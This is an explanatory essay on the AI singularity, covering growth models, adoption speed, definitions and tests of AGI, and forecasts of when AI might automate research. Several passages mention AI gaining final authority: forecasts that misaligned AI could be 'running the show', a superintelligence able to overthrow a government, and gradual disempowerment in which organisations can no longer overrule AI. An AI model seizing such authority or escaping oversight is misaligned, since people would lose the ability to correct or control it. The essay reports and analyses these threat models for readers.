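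In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied the US economy since 1950 and found that automation has mattered mainly because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year. Once machines take over a task, it benefits from that faster improvement. They estimate that if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, the private business sector would have missed out on 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The estimate depends partly on which tasks machines took over and when, information the economists got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

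They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth speeds up in both cases, because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it explodes only when machines take over the last few tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that the same weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner. AI that is superhuman only at programming might do little for growth, but someone could use it to cripple the financial system, since damage to a single link can cause very large losses.

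Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, estimate a much earlier date. Their model includes several fields of research, and progress in one raises productivity in the others. As an invented example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.7% improvement in software, and that hardware works the same way. Progress in either field alone would fade out. But if each 1% improvement in either field also produces a 0.4% improvement in the other, a 1% gain in both leads to a 1.1% gain in both, then 1.21%, and growth accelerates.

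Davidson and colleagues include a second feedback loop, in which research makes the economy richer and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

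The two models differ mainly in which historical record they extrapolate from. Jones and Tonetti use that of the US economy, where automation has been gradual, while Davidson and colleagues use that of AI, where progress has been very fast. In both models, growth can become explosive, depending on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to how seriously they take bottlenecks. Neither model can predict how fast AI will learn to do the work it can't yet do, such as most physical work.

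### Whether organisations set the pace

Even when a machine can do a task, an organisation may not be willing to let it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor put forward an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean the effects will be small.

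Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles and people who only point out the obstacles. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by simulating part of it on computers. This makes their position more useful than a simple prediction of delay, but also harder to test, because it would fit both rapid change after regulators reformed the trials and slow change without reform.

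Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the opposing view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. AI might spread faster because people had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas AI could do much of the redesign work. It might also start new companies that had no old habits to change. It would still need permission from regulators and trust from customers.

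Slow adoption would give people more time to notice gradual disempowerment, but it might not prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability, though they think institutions need serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have served people largely because institutions needed people. If so, a cautious hospital or ministry that replaced its staff with AI over 30 years could end up as unresponsive to people as one that did it in three.

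### The figures of late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At the time, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

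This is strong evidence that AI can now do a substantial amount of paid work, and that the amount is rising fast. It doesn't mean that AI could take over 41% of jobs, because a freelance client has already decided what to for, and most jobs also involve work that nobody would send to a freelancer. Someone also has to check which results are good. If checking a project takes a tenth as long as doing it, a firm that checks everything and redoes the failures still needs about 69% of its original hours. If checking takes 41% as long, the firm saves nothing. The index therefore supports the claim that AI's abilities are growing quickly, which Kapoor and colleagues accept, but it can't show how quickly firms will use them.

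Output per hour is a better guide to use. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that it was 2.1% higher in nonfarm businesses than a year before. That is close to the average since the late 1940s and at the low end of the past two years, so there was no sign yet of the acceleration that Nordhaus's first test requires. The figure fits the slow-change view and Jones and Tonetti's historical projection, but it would look much the same early in a faster change. If AI saved a third of the hours in occupations that make up 5% of all work, output per hour would rise by about 1.7%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.6 percentage points a year, which normal fluctuations could easily hide.

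Labour's share of income looks more like what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a data set that also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the gap between the two figures is not a ten-point fall. The other 50.4% includes the earnings of the self-employed and some taxes, so it does not all go to owners of capital.

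The share had also been drifting down for decades before language models existed, so the record low doesn't show that AI caused it. Even if the share fell by one percentage point every year, it would take half a century to reach zero. But a stable share would be only partly reassuring, because in a simplified scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse shortly before AI can do everything.

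None of the three figures measures who makes decisions. A bank could let AI decide every loan without any visible effect on its productivity or wage bill. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. It would also help to know whether organisations could take the decisions back. The bank could test this by having its own staff decide all its loans for a week. If too few of them still knew how, the bank would have lost some of its ability to overrule the AI, even if its managers still had the legal right to.

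## Whether the leading systems would be general AI

An AI that decides a bank's loans does not need to be able to do anything else. Narrow programs could take over much of the world's work and many of its decisions, so a singularity might put something other than AGI on top. Writers on the subject have put forward at least five candidates:

| Candidate | What would be in the lead | Would it be AGI? |
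|---|---|---|
| One general system | A single model, perhaps running as millions of copies | Yes |
| A society of general systems | Many AI agents that cooperate, trade and compete | Yes, each member |
| Specialised services | A large collection of programs that each do a narrow job | Only taken together |
| Emulated people | Copies of human brains running on computers | Yes, judging by behaviour |
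| Merged people | Human beings with machine extensions to their brains | Only the machine part, if that |

The answers in the last column depend on the test used to identify AGI, and the tests researchers have proposed give different results.

### How to test for AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating a system's performance separately from its breadth. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent" ones at least match the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the top 10% and top 1%, and "superhuman" ones outperform everyone. They rated Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of the time as general but only emerging. No system had yet reached competent AGI, which requires competence at most cognitive tasks.

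*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also places AGI at the competent level, but compares the system with the median person. This standard is much easier to meet for a task like programming, which the median person cannot do.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested a different test in October 2025. They defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, vision, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total can mislead, because a system with full marks for everything else would score 90% even if it forgot each day's work overnight, which would be an obvious handicap in a job.

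Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that people would come to see the language models of the day as the first AGI, much as they now see the ENIAC of 1945, despite its flaws, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Genewein and colleagues accept that current models are superhuman in many respects, but say the models are not yet general enough. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the present way of building models, which leaves their parameters frozen after training, will need additions such as continual learning. The two sides disagree partly about whether a general system has to do most things well or only has to be able to attempt them.

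In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models answer easy questions. They wrote 544 short questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of four closely related versions. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the set is harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions.

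The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family of questions, a model had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models passed 86% of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70%, so they must be concentrated in a few questions that it almost always gets wrong.

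People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each family to four people, and the average person got 91% right, even though the researchers had already thrown out any question that fewer than three of the four could answer. They did not ask people for 16 answers in a row. If people made mistakes at random at that rate, a person would pass about 21% of families, but if each person always failed the same families, they would pass 91%. The exam therefore shows that the best models are not perfectly dependable at easy tasks, but not that they are less dependable than people.

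Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on the visual ones and worst on those involving mathematics and logic, while the models did the reverse. Letting a model reason for longer barely helped on visual questions. It raised the share of mathematical and algorithmic question families that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed by 42 percentage points, but the share of visual ones by only 3 points.

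Whether such gaps disqualify a system depends on how many tasks AGI must be able to do. If it only has to match people at most tasks, a system that miscounts mugs could still qualify. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, define AGI as able to perform any task that people routinely perform, and the models of November 2026 fail that standard. These models' inability to keep learning seems a more serious shortfall than their visual errors, since people do most jobs far better after a year than on the first day.

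### One system or a society

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both taken seriously the idea that a single system could pull ahead of all the others. Such a system could be very large, since Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as one superintelligence. To qualify, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit these hypothetical experts to 2010 technology so that the experts can't win by building a superintelligence first.

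Copying makes this conceivable. If a model learns a new skill in training, its developer can load the new parameters onto every machine that runs it. Copies can also pool what they learn during training.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single ascending mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy they helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next jump to involve billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents, growing "like a city".

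They also cite an experiment on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Without being trained to, the models simulated arguments between different points of view, and amplifying these arguments made the models more accurate on hard problems. In related work, models rewarded only for correct answers began to simulate such arguments more.

This finding supports the single-system view at least as well, because a model that can hold the whole debate by itself may not need a society around it. The historical argument has a similar weakness. People had to improve their institutions because they couldn't improve their brains, whereas AI developers can improve both individual models and how models work together.

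Good organisation also doesn't appear by itself. Evans and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of an AI society. *Superminds Test* (2026) tested the agents there as a group and found that they did not outperform individual frontier models on complex reasoning. They rarely combined information that different agents held, and often failed at trivial coordination. Most posts got no reply. This is good evidence that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence, but weaker evidence about a company's agents, which have assigned jobs and a common task.

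A society benefits less from variety when its members make the same mistakes. In one of Kelly and colleagues' question sets, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a question about spatial relationships, though they seldom failed the other three versions. The models came from three rival companies, so consulting a competitor's model would usually not have helped.

Whether a million copies count as one system or a society matters most for who holds final authority. Copies that pursue a single aim are in effect one actor. If the same copies work for a thousand rival firms, each firm can use its own to check on the others. Evans and colleagues want governments to build such checks deliberately, for example by having a labour department's AI audit a company's hiring algorithm. The audit would be of little use if both systems had the same blind spots.

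### A collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general agents are unnecessary. He expected a growing collection of AI services, such as translation and engineering design, that would eventually cover almost every task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could produce a service for diagnosing crop diseases if nobody had built one yet. He called this Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 talk on the Effective Altruism website, he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. Agents would be among the system's products but would not drive its progress.

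People would find it easier to keep final authority over services than over a general agent, because each service has a limited job. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, and give the plausible example of a firm that loses business while it waits for human approval.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork AGI", in which general ability emerges from a network of agents without anyone planning it. Suppose somebody wants a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent assembles the result. None of them could have produced the report alone. If such a network could routinely do this across enough fields, it would amount to AGI, though it might have no clear moment of arrival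 and might go unnoticed at first. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as AGI in a weaker sense if it hired people for the few tasks its agents couldn't do, provided the agents set the objectives.

Since 2019, developers have mostly trained large general models instead, and the same model now translates, writes software and proves theorems. Drexler's account has held up better as a description of how people use AI, because many products break a job into bounded tasks and send each to a different model or tool, though those models are often general.

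### Emulated and merged people

In the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagined that people would learn to emulate brains before they found another way to build AGI. Employers would make huge numbers of copies of the few hundred most productive people, and a typical copy would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The economy would double every month or so, and ordinary people would be retired and live on their investments. Hanson thought the era might last a year or two, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years.

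Emulations would be general from the start, since they would inherit every human ability, including learning on the job, but they are hard to make. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not specify how each neuron behaves. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, so if emulations ever arrive, superhuman AI researchers may well have developed them, in which case the emulations would start out behind those AIs.

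Kurzweil expects people to remain the most advanced by connecting their brains to computers. If this increased their intelligence a billionfold, as he predicts, the biological part would supply about a billionth of the merged mind's intelligence. Such a mind might still feel like a person and want what that person wanted. But neurons are slow, so a merged mind that used them to check each decision would be at a disadvantage against a machine that didn't.

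Chess offers a small precedent: in the mid-2000s, teams of people and programs could beat the best programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, the human contribution shrank until it was rarely worth having. Evans and colleagues hope for a more durable partnership, in which one person directs many agents or one AI serves many people. These arrangements already exist and need no surgery. People in them could keep authority long after they stopped improving the work, but their authority would then come from law and ownership rather than from merging with AI.

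### Whether generality wins

Stockfish is still better at chess than any general model. If specialised programs kept such leads in most fields, no general system would lead in overall capability. But a general AI that can run software can use Stockfish, just as people can. It would decide whether to play chess and use Stockfish to choose the moves.

OpenAI's protein research is a more useful test because the company applied both general and specialised models to the same problem. Its earlier work used GPT-4b micro, which OpenAI said it had trained on protein data. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code.

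凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) attached to their targets, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so the difference may partly reflect how hard the targets were or how the laboratories measured success.

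OpenAI also compared the programs on a computer benchmark that requires a design to preserve a given structural feature. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. A newer, unreleased OpenAI model produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that result, but it suggests that specialised programs may lose their lead in protein design, even though Stockfish has kept its lead in chess.

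Specialised models have a stronger advantage in cost than in ability. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Specialised models would get cheaper too, but a firm has less reason to maintain many of them once a general model costs almost nothing to run. Genewein and colleagues make an exception for contests such as cyber-defence, where each side has to keep buying the best model available.

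This evidence best fits a combination of several of the candidates. Many copies of a general model would coordinate the work and call on specialised programs where those were still better or cheaper. The specialised programs might do a large share of the work but would have little influence over its purpose.

### Whether an explosion needs AGI

An intelligence explosion could start before any system met a strict definition of AGI. Chalmers's restated argument requires only an ability that helps a system build successors with more of the same ability, and skill at AI research would qualify. Recent economic models make a similar assumption. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that one of the main models assumes AI can do research and development as well as a person, without assuming anything about its other skills. Drexler went further and argued that the most direct path to an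 explosion does not involve AGI agents, because a laboratory could automate its research with various specialised tools.

The objection to Drexler is that research is a much broader skill than chess. A researcher has to read other people's work, decide which question matters and recognise when an approach has failed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had enough engineering skill but too little judgement, and it is hard to see which narrow tool would have supplied that judgement. A system that could do all of this would probably also be good at a lot of other work that people do at a computer. A program as narrow as Stockfish is therefore unlikely to start an intelligence explosion.

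A broad system with serious gaps could still advance AI research. Poor vision would matter little, since the work is mostly text and code. Unreliability matters more, because a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step project without a mistake only 37% of the time. But researchers can catch many software mistakes by running the code, and an AI can do the same. Even an inability to learn from experience might not rule a system out, since a model with frozen parameters can still help design the next one.

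The gaps would matter more if the explosion had to spread beyond software. Designing a chip is mostly computer work, but building a factory to make it requires either machines that can see and handle objects or a large number of people. AI researchers could try to fill these gaps themselves. They might improve vision fairly quickly, since it is easy to check whether a model has counted the objects in an image correctly. They would probably take longer to improve abilities that a system can practise only through slow experiments or years of dealing with the same people. On this path, AGI would arrive during the explosion or after it had stalled.

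AGI might also arrive first without starting an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues require AGI only to match the median person at most cognitive tasks, and the median person cannot do AI research. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, and research could be one of them, but their definition does not require it. So even a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive would not establish when an explosion will begin.

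## When it might happen

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events. AGI, the full automation of AI research, superintelligence and AI holding power could come years apart, but journalists often report a forecast of one as a forecast of another.

Two groups define their events fairly precisely. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, uses the first three terms below. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses the other two.

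| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
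| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |

A superhuman AI researcher would not necessarily make people redundant, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, and a mixed team might still do better than either. Top-expert-dominating AI would count as AGI by almost any standard. Some forecasters call it superintelligence, though the usual definition requires a large lead over people.

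None of these terms refers to power, but Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, forecast when AI might gain it in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He gave a one-in-three chance that, unless companies slow down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That would be something like a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo made a stronger claim in a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, saying that without a substantial slowdown, misaligned AI will probably be "running the show" in a couple of years. This would mean that AI had final authority.

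### Earlier predictions

In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years away.

Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match the processing power of the human brain by 2010. He put that power at about ten trillion operations a second, which the fastest machines reached in the early 2000s. Those machines were still far from human intelligence because nobody knew how to write the software. An accurate hardware forecast is therefore little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

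Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looked extreme for many years and is now later than some leading forecasts. He puts the singularity 16 years after that, in 2045, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to go from automating AI research to surpassing experts at everything within a year or so. Forecasters who agree about when AI will reach human level can still disagree by more than a decade about when a singularity would follow, because they disagree about how strong the feedback loop will be.

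### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The survey described the argument as the claim that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. 12% of respondents thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17% thought it "likely", 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

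The 29% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Each answer covered a range of probabilities, with "quite likely" meaning more than 80%. If everyone meant the middle of the range they chose, the average probability was about 43%, so respondents took the argument more seriously than a reader might assume from the 29% alone.

Newer studies of this question have been small. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes two earlier interview studies, one with eight researchers and one with five. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about the effects of automating AI research.

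The large surveys cover general ability instead. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their forecast for full automation of labour reached 50% only in 2116. But machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first.

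*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this 69-year gap as evidence that a question's wording strongly affects the answer. It describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical person, but the survey's definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. The weaker definition makes the gap look more reasonable than it is.

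The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

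The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that it happens before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). On the same figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

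Different definitions don't explain most of the gap between this date and the AI Futures Project's. Top-expert-dominating AI has to beat the very best people, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The panel's requirements about cost and agreement could add a few years, but hardly two decades.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have already proved too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

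In spring 2026, the median expert also predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Even if the task length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027. Seven months is the doubling time METR originally found for tasks that AI completes half the time.

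Mathematics and programming are two of the areas where AI has improved fastest, so the panel may be less wrong about managers or lawyers. Its members also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute also asks how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. They gave level 10 an 11% chance, which is roughly the panel's closest estimate of the probability of a singularity by then.

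In December 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected an easier milestone, "weakly general AI", to arrive sooner, in October 2027. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly simple Turing test, score well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common sense, and learn to play the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could meet all of these requirements and still be useless for AI research.

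### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about a fictional company that goes from fully automating programming to building superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year, not their median, the year by which they gave a 50% chance. The median is later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder as 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050.

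Kokotajlo's own median has moved in both directions, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and later updates:

| Date of forecast | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
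| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The forecast year stayed the same between August and December 2025, but the December forecast was for an automated coder, an easier milestone than AGI, so the forecast had effectively moved later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the group's new model put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it treated the automation of AI research more carefully. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier.

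In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this figure to 75%.

By August the group had three ways to date the automated coder, based on the length of tasks AI can do, on AI companies' revenue, and on how much AI speeds up programmers. It preferred the last of these, which it calls uplift. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, uplift is 2 and the gain is 1. In the simple version of the method, the gain doubles at regular intervals:

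months to go = doubling time × log₂(gain needed ÷ gain now)

Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20, and that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months. Reaching 20 would then take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. Changing the doubling time to 3.5 months, which fits surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027. Keeping five months but starting from an uplift of only 1.2 moves it to May 2029. That starting figure is the top of the range from a METR study, a range METR itself thought was too low.

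The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

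In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Continue AI's recent improvement in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in how much each capability gain speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
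| Continue the shift of Anthropic's research tasks to AI | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters in the group now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

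These methods are far from independent, since most use data from the same company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of as little as 1.3 or as much as 3. If it had risen by a factor of 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would have sped work up by a factor of only about 1.2, and the group's main reason for changing its mind would be much weaker.

The February 2027 date is especially doubtful. To get it, the group threw out every model run that didn't match METR's estimate, which left only runs that were very unlikely under the model. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because it leaves something out, the remaining runs may also be wrong about what comes next. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no strong conclusions.

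Kokotajlo's record is still a reason to take the forecasts seriously. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But a forecaster who is good at predicting the next few years of a trend may not be able to predict what happens when the trend starts to accelerate itself.

### Other forecasts of late 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues tentatively estimate that AI will be able to automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They extrapolate from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, assuming that length keeps doubling about every three months, as it has recently. AI would still fail at projects of that length half the time, so companies might still need human researchers.

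In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics, from winning a gold medal in a school competition in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. Toby Ord points out that there is very little evidence yet that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that this matters less for AI research than for mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work. A system that could persistently try combinations of existing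 ideas would be enormously valuable to those companies. His example is the transformer, which a friend of his at an AI company thinks people could have invented two years earlier from ideas already known.

This is a good argument that AI needn't be profound to speed up AI research, but the comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a computer can often check a proof with little compute, whereas a shortage of compute for experiments could hold AI research back.

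Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave Patel a much later median date for full automation, 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for one, and puts the probability at 10–20% over the next three years. His 2040 median is compatible with his 20% estimate because a forecaster can expect slow progress and still see a fair chance of a sudden advance.

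### Why forecasters disagree

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Suppose AI could complete eight-hour tasks in September 2026. If task length doubled every three months, it would reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by mid-2028, 21 months later. If it doubled every seven months, as METR first reported, it would reach 64 hours, or just over a week and a half, by the same date. To choose between these trends, forecasters have to assume either that a recent acceleration will last or that it won't.

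The forecast date also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as in METR's tests when the results are easy and cheap to check. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it can handle only a half or a third of the length in METR's tests. The easily checked tasks it can handle are therefore 40 to 60 times as long as the randomly chosen ones. If length doubles every 131 days, closing that gap takes about two years, so two people could agree on the trend and still give dates about two years apart.

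People also start from different views about how plausible an explosion is. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 5% chance within three years and another gives it 40%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. The first should move to about 17% and the second to about 73%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could read the same METR report and end up about as far apart as Erdil and Kokotajlo. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* acknowledges that any forecast of takeoff speed needs intuitive judgement, because the evidence is not strong enough to settle the matter.

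Incentives may influence these forecasts. AI companies can attract investors and staff by predicting rapid progress, and organisations that warn about AI get more attention if the danger seems close. Surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged that unlikely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Incentives don't explain every forecast, since Erdil has one of the later dates despite working for a leading AI company, and Kokotajlo has one of the earliest despite having left one.

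### What a pause would change

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A government or company could slow it down, which would delay the milestones without making the forecasts wrong.

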